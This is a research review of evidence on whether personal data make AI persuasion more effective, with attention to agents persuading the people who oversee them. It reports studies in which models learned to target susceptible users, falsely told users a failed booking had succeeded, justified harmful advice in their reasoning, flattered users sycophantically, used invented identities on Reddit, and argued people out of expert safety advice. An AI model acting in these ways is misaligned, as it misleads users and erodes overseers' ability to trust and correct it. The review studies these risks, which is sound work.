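After the fifth day, participants completed a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average than the control group (P = 0.03), but they did not clearly accept more impossible ones. The result for plausible suggestions was exploratory and came from one of many tests, with no correction for their number, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it may be harmless, since accepting a plausible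 suggestion is often the right choice.

Personalization initially made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. After the first conversation, their self-reported inclination was lower by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues think the instructions to personalize may explain the difference. This matters for interpreting other trials that supplied personal data and extra instructions together, because instructions can change how people respond even when there are no data to use.

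Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, where the estimated gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. A one-session experiment might therefore understate the effect personal data can have once people are used to them.

It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up. In the expert trials, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the gain from personal data fades at that rate, about 0.17 of the 0.43 points would remain after a month, too little for almost any study to detect. But an assistant that talks to the same overseer every day can repeat its arguments before the effect fades, and it needs her agreement only when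 she approves something. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Repeated contact also produces more personal data. The number of personal details participants revealed to the chatbot rose over the five days in every group, and rose faster when the chatbot had a memory. People in the memory group did not report opening up more than the others did, so they may not have noticed that they were telling it more.

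## Field trials and observation of real use

Participants in persuasion experiments read a message because researchers pay them to. Elsewhere, a message first has to get someone's attention, and personal data might help with that even if it adds little to the argument. Field trials include this step, and they also record what people do, such as clicking on an ad or buying a product.

### Facebook Likes as a stand-in for personality

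Sandra Matz led the best-known field trials of personality targeting seven years before she published her experiments with ChatGPT. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes, the pages and topics users had said they liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database of users who had taken a personality test and shared their Likes, so they could look for Likes that correlated with a trait. People who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, for example, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. An advertiser could then reach a mostly introverted audience without a profile of anyone in it. The signal was weak, since the two audiences in the first campaign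 differed in extraversion by only about 0.74 standard deviations.

That campaign sold beauty products to British women. Designers made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts, and the researchers aimed both sets at both audiences. Women who saw ads that matched their audience's personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something (95% interval 1.25 to 1.90), though no more likely to click. Purchases were rare, so this amounts to about 5 extra per 100,000 women reached. The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience. Matched ads got 1.38 times as many clicks per person reached and 1.31 times as many installs.

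Both campaigns compared ads matched to people's personalities with ads written for the opposite personality. An advertiser without personal data would do better to test the ads and send everyone the best one. The published counts show roughly how well that would have worked.

| Audience | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people, matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
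| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

The ads for introverts did fairly well with both audiences. If everyone had seen them, average purchases would have been 13.6 per 100,000, compared with 15.1 when each audience saw its matched ads. Measured against showing everyone the introvert ads, the gain from targeting falls from 54% to about 11%, with an interval of roughly −2% to 24%. For the crossword app, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so targeting gained nothing over showing it to everyone. These comparisons slightly overstate how well the single-ad strategy would do, because the best ad was chosen after the results were known.

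Only the third campaign used an ordinary ad for comparison. A game company was already advertising a puzzle game to women who liked similar games, and this audience turned out to be introverted. The company's standard ad began "Ready? FIRE!", while the new one began "Phew! Hard day?" The new ad got 30% more clicks and 15% more installs per person reached, or about 50 extra installs per 100,000 people. If hardly anyone would have installed the game without an ad, 15% is a fair estimate of the amplification. However, it comes from one pair of ads, and the gentler one may be better for any audience. Matz and colleagues offer other evidence that this does not explain the whole gain.

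The new ad seems to have worked mainly by getting attention. About 57% of those who clicked on the standard ad installed the game, compared with 51% for the new one. The extra people the new ad attracted may have been less interested in the game, so its lower install rate doesn't prove that its text was less convincing. In the beauty campaign, by contrast, purchases rose but clicks did not.

### Who saw which ad

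Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that these campaigns did not assign people to ads at random. An advertiser chooses a broad audience, but the platform decides which members of it see each ad, favoring those it predicts will respond. The groups that saw different ads could therefore have differed before seeing them.

In an invented example, eager shoppers buy at a rate of 50 per 100,000 and everyone else at 5 per 100,000, whichever ad they see. If the platform happens to show one ad to a group with 30% eager shoppers and another to a group with 15%, the first ad will sell 1.57 times as much, even though neither ad is more persuasive. That is about the size of the effect in the beauty campaign.

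Matz and her coauthors replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their findings held up when they adjusted for age, but that adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as interest in cosmetics. If Facebook was looking for people likely to click, its choices should have affected clicks first, so the lack of a difference in clicks supports their reply. But one crossword ad reached 18,210 people low in openness and the other reached 8,926, so the platform may well have delivered them differently.

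A later experiment confirmed that the wording of an ad can change who sees it. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ran ads on Meta's platforms for the same newspaper article, with the same picture and no limits on age or gender, and changed only the text. With no text, 63% of the people reached were men. Text that a language model wrote in a style meant for women lowered that share to 54%. Text for young adults that stressed parts of the article suited to them raised their share from 41% to 49%. But two of the three texts for people over 55 reduced that group's share from 14% to about 8%.

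This makes the objection more convincing, though it does not show that delivery caused the 2017 results. The American Marketing Association's *Can you trust your ad data?* (2025) reasonably argues that such tests can predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings, but can't support the causal conclusions that a randomized experiment can.

### Live ads written by language models

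The main experiment in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* tested whether personalized text gets more people to like, share, comment on or save an ad. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, wrote ads for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. The researchers scored the ads with GPT-4o and picked high-scoring ones for a single travel article. For each audience in the United Kingdom, they ran a generic ad, a picture without text, and three kinds of personalized ad. The first kind adapted the tone, the second added themes that might interest the group, and the third stressed parts of the article that suited the group.

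| Share of people reached who engaged | Generic | Adapted tone | Added themes | Adapted emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Over 55 | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

The paper concludes that personalization did not consistently raise engagement, and that an adapted tone significantly lowered it among older adults. But its statistical model compares every ad with the picture alone, so it doesn't directly test personalized text against generic text. Pooling the published figures allows a rough comparison, in which about 22.0% of people engaged with the personalized ads and 20.6% with the generic ones, a difference of 1.4 percentage points with an interval of about −0.5 to 3.2. The data are compatible with no gain or with a relative gain of up to about 15%.

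The gain among women, about 5 points, is larger than chance would usually produce. However, 26% of women also engaged with the picture alone, so the generic text may simply have been poor. The paper acknowledges that the platform chose who saw each ad, as in the 2017 campaigns.

Personalized ads cost less per response than the generic ad in six of the twelve comparisons, the same in three and more in three. In every group, at least one personalized ad cost less than the generic one, with the largest saving among young adults (10 cents instead of 13). But with three personalized ads competing against one generic ad, the cheapest is likely to be personalized even if personalization does nothing.

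Choosing which products to advertise to a person may matter much more than tailoring an ad's wording to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension, which replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones for some of them. Clicks on ads fell sharply. An untargeted ad may offer fishing gear to someone who doesn't fish, and better wording won't fix that. This result fits Binder's argument for finding a proposal that suits the person. But people can click on an ad for something they already want without changing their minds.

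### Why people's preferences did not predict their behavior

In a related survey, 800 people saw the generic travel ad and the three personalized ones side by side. When asked which ad they would be most likely to engage with online, 37% of women chose the generic one, and 14% to 16% chose each of the personalized ones. On the live platform, however, women engaged with the generic ad least.

The way the survey counted preferences may explain part of the reversal. The three personalized ads split the votes of people who liked personalization, and together received 45% of women's choices. The generic ad was still the most popular single option, so this can't explain all of it.

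The two tests also put people in different situations. People comparing four ads can see which one is aimed at "women like you" and may dislike it, while people scrolling past a single ad have nothing to compare it with and spend perhaps a second on it. The survey also recruited paid volunteers, whereas the platform looked for users who were likely to respond. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

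People were no better at predicting what would work on others. Older adults most often said that the ad with an adapted tone would appeal to their peers (38%), but it got the least engagement of the four texts. They may have been judging which ad sounded most like it was written for older people. An overseer who says she prefers a certain style of explanation from her assistant could likewise be wrong about which style persuades her.

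### A covert experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in an experiment. A poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, which gives researchers a public record of persuasion.

Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, and that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

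The experiment had three arms. In the generic arm, according to Dataconomy, the language model received only the title and text of the post. In the personalized arm, it also received guesses at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model made these guesses from the author's posting history, according to 404 Media's first report. In the third arm, the comments imitated the forum's own style.

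The headline result was that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* (2025). Early accounts described the success rates of the personalized and generic arms as close, so most of that advantage did not depend on the inferred profile. There is no final figure for each arm. The university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* (2025).

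Even a full set of results would leave the value of personal data uncertain. After removing deleted posts, the team analyzed nearly 500 conversations, or about 165 per arm if the split was even. If about 15% of comments in the generic arm succeeded, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only gains of about 11 percentage points or more. Personal data could therefore have made the model 50% more persuasive without producing a statistically significant difference.

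Authors on this forum usually explain their opinions, so the model could respond to their actual reasons without a profile, as it could in the conversation trials. A reviewer who writes down why she rejected a code change gives an agent the same kind of information.

The comments also included false personal stories. 404 Media reports that some accounts claimed to be rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, or Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented experience could make an argument more moving whether or not it is tailored to the reader, and the published totals don't show how many deltas depended on one. The advantage over human commenters may therefore be partly due to lying.

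Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to the experiment. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, presents the work as research into the danger that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate opinion. But the experiment exposed users to that kind of manipulation and profiled them without permission. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

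### Persuasive in experiments, hard to find in elections

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very few, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-argue expert persuaders. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. About 90% of the spending came from Republicans, who lost badly and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much of a real audience either, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

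The election result is weak evidence of AI's persuasiveness because many other things affect an election, and an AI-generated ad is very different from a conversation. The text message figures are more informative. For every 100,000 voters contacted, 1,700 replied, and between 170 and 340 of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Suppose each conversation with someone who replied raised their chance of voting for the candidate by 10 percentage points, about the size of the strongest effects in the election trials by Lin and colleagues. The campaign would gain 170 votes per 100,000 people contacted, far too few to detect given a polling error of four points. A chatbot could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still have almost no visible effect.

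Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only 25% to 52% because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though the AI's words cost almost nothing.

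Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places current AI's general persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, which test narrow tasks such as getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus. That is a reasonable correction to claims of superhuman persuasion. But Linch's definition of persuasive ability also includes building relationships and shaping mass opinion, so an AI could rank fairly low on it and still be very good at winning approval for a particular request.

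The Reddit experiment fits poorly with the view that persuasion weakens outside the laboratory. Linch points out that contractors for OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the Zurich accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. The percentiles come from different measures, and the Zurich accounts could lie about who they were. Still, the AI did well in a real setting where people had asked for arguments and were reading the replies.

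### When the reader is already paying attention

None of this evidence from elections compares personalized messages with generic ones, so it can't directly show what personal data add. But the importance of attention suggests that the value of personal data could depend on the setting. If mentioning a voter's neighborhood raised the reply rate from 1.7% to 2.5%, for example, the campaign would persuade 47% more people, even if the conversations that followed were no more persuasive.

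An overseer is already supposed to read what the system writes. An agent that asks a reviewer to approve a database change doesn't have to compete with other content for her attention, so it has less to gain from using personal data to attract it. Tadepalli's other reasons for doubting the experiments may also apply less to her. He suggests that participants hold their opinions weakly and trust the AI by default. A reviewer may likewise have no settled opinion about an unfamiliar change, and may trust an agent whose last fifty changes worked. In these respects, her situation is closer to the conversation experiments than to an election.

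Influence at work would also be harder to see than influence on voters. Nobody polls reviewers before and after a code review, and an approval that an agent won by persuasion looks the same in the records as one it deserved. Even on Reddit, where every comment was public, the moderators of a well-run forum learned of the Zurich experiment only after it had ended. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and the lack of visible effects there is weak evidence about workplaces.

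A lack of evidence is equally consistent with hidden influence and with no influence, so casual observation is a poor way to find out which is true. If an agent's use of personal data raised a reviewer's approval rate from 80% to 82%, an organization would need about 6,000 personalized requests and 6,000 generic ones to detect the difference reliably. A single reviewer might take years to make that many decisions.

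## What AI models do with what they know about a user

In nearly all trials so far, researchers told the model to persuade someone. A deployed assistant normally has no such instruction, so its influence on an overseer also depends on whether it tries to persuade her and on what its training has rewarded it for doing with details about people.

### Ability and inclination

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to persuade, its willingness to persuade when asked, and its tendency to persuade unasked. All the tests it compares instruct the model to persuade, so they don't measure the last of these, and a low score may only mean that the model refused.

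Whether a model refuses to influence others depends heavily on the kind of influence. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents had to influence other AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the conversations that called for coercion and 69% of those that called for deception, but in only 13% of those that called for persuasion. Most of the refusals came from this model. In simulated tests, models have also used private information about people as a threat, which is coercion because it narrows a person's options. The persuasion estimates don't cover such threats because they come from people who could disagree without being penalized.

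Models sometimes argue for a claim without being told to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) paired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, with simulated users who doubted a claim. The model tried to convince them on some topics, but never when the claim was plainly harmful. Steering its internal activity toward an "evil" or sycophantic character made little difference. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies when they explicitly steered a model toward manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Most of these cues were appeals to fear or guilt, or attacks on other people.

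These rates may not carry over to other tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in six simulated environments and found that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model. In some tasks, incentives in the prompt changed a model's behavior only when they introduced a new reward rather than restating the goal.

### How training on approval can lead to targeting

Developers commonly train models on human feedback. People say which replies they prefer, a second model learns to score replies by predicting those preferences, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some developers also use reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. If people approve of replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more common. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes replies less accurate.

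Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a simple case, a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability p, and every reply that agrees scores g points higher than every reply that corrects the user. The probability of agreement after training is then

p′ = p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p)

β measures how strongly training favors high scores over staying close to the original model. If p is 0.2 and both β and g are 1, agreement rises from 20% to 40%. If p is only 0.01, it rises to 2.7%, so training has little to amplify when the model almost always corrects the claim. When scores vary from reply to reply, strong training can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average, because a few agreeable replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

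An invented example shows how the same process can produce targeting. Suppose 2% of users score agreement 1 point higher than correction, and everyone else scores it 1 point lower. If nothing in the text distinguishes these users, training follows the average, and agreement falls from 20% to 8.7% for everybody. If the text does distinguish them, training treats the two groups separately, and agreement rises to 40% with the susceptible 2% and falls to 8.4% with the others. The overall rate is then 9.1%, so an audit of the average alone would hardly detect the difference.

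How much people reward agreement depends on who gives the feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often in all three, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often largest where the user was right. On false or indefensible moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while paid annotators in five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one.

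Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 snapshots of 30 open models at different stages of training. Most of the models already gave in to users before developers trained them on preferences. Later training raised or lowered the average rate and largely determined which questions a model gave in on. Two models built from the same base can therefore give in at similar average rates but on different questions.

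### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated an early example of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, called "gameable" in the paper, approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge. The model also received a short background on each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

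Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the background did not imply that anyone was gullible, so any cue that distinguishes the two groups may be enough. As in the invented example, the problem did not show up in the averages, and the model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

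These users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model was telling them what they hoped to hear. In another setting, closer to persuasion, users were undecided about something like trying a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share who went ahead. But the researchers had set up all these users to enjoy the harmful choice and rate the chatbot higher afterward. The study therefore shows targeting and persuasion separately, but it doesn't show a model picking out the people whose decisions it can change.

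In a third setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. An overseer who sees only an agent's summary of its work is in a similar position.

When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Someone reading that reasoning for signs of bad intent might therefore miss the problem.

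The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to give this kind of feedback. They also found that harmful behavior emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which are up to three times the size of the Llama model. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them, although it may get some if they chat with it before rating it.

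Later work supports parts of this account. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also used simulated users, some of whom wanted validation for drinking or smoking while others were open to advice. It found that safety training could reduce or increase harmful behavior, depending on the design of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model on real users' "love" reactions. People often gave these at the end of a chat, and the share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some chats, the model said goodbye at every turn.

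In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model noticeably sycophantic, then withdrew it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *expanding on sycophancy* adds that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have contributed, along with changes to memory and other parts of the system. Neither this case nor the goodbyes involved a model that learned to treat susceptible users differently, so the evidence for such targeting still comes from simulations.

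### Warmth and independence

A sycophantic model changes what it says to suit the user, and an experiment that measures persuasion by how much users change their minds can miss the harm this does. Suppose a reviewer wrongly believes that a code change needs no tests. If an agent agrees with her, her opinion stays the same and the experiment records no persuasive effect, even though an accurate answer would have changed her mind.

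In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested how personal details change a model's replies. They gave nine models a randomly chosen description of the user, including age, job, education and personality, with no instructions on how to use it. Another model compared each personalized reply with a generic one. If the description had no effect, the personalized reply would score higher on each quality about 50% of the time.

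| Task | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging whether the user was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | – | – | 70% |

Personal details made advice warmer and less direct, but also more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. When the user had behaved badly, personal details made replies gentler without changing how much blame the model assigned. In debates, they made the model more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the model's role. As an adviser, it can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while as a peer it tends to use them to avoid conflict.

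That explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too. In the debates, the user stated an opinion about the model's argument, while in the advice task the researchers had reduced each problem to a short question. The percentages measure how often the judge noticed a difference, not how large it was.

When Kelley and Riedl replaced the description with neutral text for one of the models, the debate effect disappeared, so extra text alone did not cause it. When personalization used only demographic facts, the personalized reply was the more open one 84% of the time after the user disagreed. In earlier experiments, such facts made GPT-4's written arguments little or no more persuasive, so they may change a model's manner more than its power to persuade.

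The result was different in longer debates, where one copy of a model defended a position against another for ten rounds. A description of the opponent did not make the defender change sides more often. The defender changed sides significantly more often only when the opponent also based its arguments on invented personal experience, which changed the arguments themselves. On factual questions, personal details did not consistently increase sycophancy.

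Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured errors more directly. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular simulated user when it shouldn't, and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Giving the model a different user's profile made little difference, so the content of the profile mattered. These figures measure how often models agreed, not how much people changed their opinions, so they aren't comparable with the gain of less than half a point in the large conversation trials.

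### Stored memories and long conversations

Assistants usually build a profile of a user from earlier conversations rather than receiving one from a researcher, and how they build it can make a large difference to their replies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing.

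| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Added by the full history | Added by a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 points | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 points | 33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short summary of a student had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the summary came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the data. Long conversations with no personal content also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

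Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no such effect from length alone. A long series of science and coding questions reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. A long conversation with personal content increased it by about 2 points, even when the content was about someone else. The profile also had less effect when it came far before the question. It added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 after a long technical conversation, and 1.82 after a long conversation with the same user, perhaps because that conversation already contained much of the same information.

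Memory software can also lose the part of a conversation that would have prevented a mistake. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated chats in which a user expressed a misconception to an assistant. Three commercial memory systems condensed the chats into short notes and gave them to a model along with a later question. The researchers counted how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's misconception on questions it otherwise got right. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full chat and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time with only the notes. On science questions, the rate was 1.1% with the chat and at most 3.7% with the notes.

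Bensal and colleagues think the notes include the user's opinion but omit the assistant's correction. Their tests with Mem0, the system behind the 41.2% figure, support this. The rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original chat had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism. An engineer's assistant could store her view that a library is safe without storing the warning it gave her.

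The notes sometimes helped. When the user's stored opinion was right, the models correctly answered between 72% and 87% of the moral questions they had otherwise got wrong. The models gave a lot of weight to the stored opinion whether or not it was right, which is a broader problem than flattery.

Notes about a user's identity or expertise can also be risky to store, because a model may flatter her identity or defer to her expertise. For example, a note that a reviewer is an expert in security could make an agent less likely to point out her mistakes. *PersistBench* (2026) tests both kinds of note. More advanced memory may not solve the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants use personal details where they don't belong. Adding memory reduced scores by 26% to 61%, and systems that summarized users or modeled their character tended to do worse than simple text search. *MemSyco-Bench*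 (2026) tests whether an agent can ignore, limit or update a memory as well as use it.

### Inferring a profile from ordinary text

A model with memory turned off still gets personal data, because people reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary requests. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer those facts about 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

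The researchers scored the model's guesses about users with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every member of a group and wrongly includes nobody. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of what revealed their country and gender, so an assistant could quickly form a rough picture of a new user.

The model's picture of a user is often a stereotype. The model tended to assume that users who discussed technical topics were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It classified half of the women as men, misjudged the country of about half of the Pakistani users, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Messages based on such guesses would often be tailored to the wrong profile, and in several of the earlier experiments, messages tailored to the wrong profile persuaded less well than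 a generic message.

Inferences about politics and personality are harder to score. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 71% of the students said GPT-4.1 Mini described their political views at least somewhat accurately, and 45% said so of Claude Sonnet 4. People may be generous when they judge descriptions of themselves, but the inferences did seem to affect the models' replies. Having a student's conversation history did not by itself bring a model's explanations of policy closer to the student's views. When the model had inferred those views very accurately, its explanations moved closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

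*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) used a stricter test, comparing three models' guesses from 555 interviews with the interviewees' scores on standard personality questionnaires. The guesses had limited accuracy, and having the models reason step by step did not improve their guesses about individual traits. This is a problem for a persuader that relies on psychological matching, since a model without questionnaire results would have to infer those traits from text.

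A model can respond to a trait without naming it. Williams and colleagues rewarded a model for replies that earned approval, not for describing users correctly, and it still learned to treat gameable users differently. A coding agent trained on approvals could learn to write shorter explanations for reviewers who send brief comments, without inferring that they are busy. Tests that ask a model to describe its user would miss this kind of personalization.

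## How far the findings carry over to people who oversee AI

Most people in persuasion experiments interact with the AI once and aren't responsible for the consequences of their answers. An overseer may be held accountable for what she approves, and may work with the same agent for a year. Very few studies have measured how easily an AI system persuades overseers. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, name personalization as a factor that could make such persuasion more effective, but they don't estimate its effect.

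Applying the earlier estimates to overseers therefore requires some inference. Each difference between overseers and trial participants can change the total effect of persuasion, the amplification from personal data, or both. One can rise while the other falls, because amplification is measured as a share of the generic message's effect.

### An AI adviser that argued against experts

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closest to an overseer's situation, because participants had to weigh human experts' safety recommendation against an AI's argument that the recommendation was excessive. They read about Harborview, a fictional city with worsening floods. Experts had recommended a budget that set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, leaving less for other public services. The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, said whether they would approve this budget and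 rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

Participants then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again. The researchers had instructed it to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, without telling participants. The assistant never recommended a decision, but it ended its answers by encouraging people to re-evaluate the budget. It had the same counterarguments for everyone. For half the participants it explained them through analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and for half it used a warm tone, with praise and emojis.

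| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, generic | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, generic | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, contextualized | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral, generic assistant reduced confidence the most. With a warm tone, the contextualized version did about 4 points better than the generic one, but chance could explain that difference. Averaged over both tones, contextualization changed the effect by −1.7 points (interval −6.4 to 2.9).

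The decisions changed far more than the confidence ratings. The share of participants who approved the budget fell from 71.5% before the conversation to 33.4% afterwards. No group answered twice without talking to an AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have switched anyway. But 57% of those who first approved the budget switched to rejection, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approval. Those rates would have been much closer if people had been changing their answers at random.

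Contextualization did not increase reversals. Across both tones, 55.3% of approvers switched after talking to a contextualized assistant and 58.9% after talking to a generic one. The interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +8 percentage points, so a gain of more than 8 points would be hard to reconcile with this result.

For overseers, the size of the reversal matters more than the ranking of the four assistants. People can accept that a budget is too high and still respect the experts who proposed it, so decisions can change a lot even when confidence falls only modestly. Most persuasion trials record only opinions, so they may understate how many approvals an AI could win.

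The experiment also made persuasion easy. The city was invented, a wrong decision had no consequences for participants, and the experts could not reply. The assistant's claims were opinions that nobody could check. The personal data covered people's backgrounds but not how they had voted on the budget, so the assistant could not address anyone's actual reasons for approving it.

### When personal details did change decisions

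Another recent experiment with the same model found a benefit from personal data. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence could support any order. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. For half the participants, the AI had a profile with their age, occupation, income, household and values, and it had to connect every reply to at least one concrete fact about their life. Both groups received the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments.

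With the profile, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. To see whether people followed the AI, the researchers measured the distance between each person's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places each company would have to move for the two to match. The distance can be 0, 2 or 4. On average, it fell by 1.48 with the profile and by 0.98 without it.

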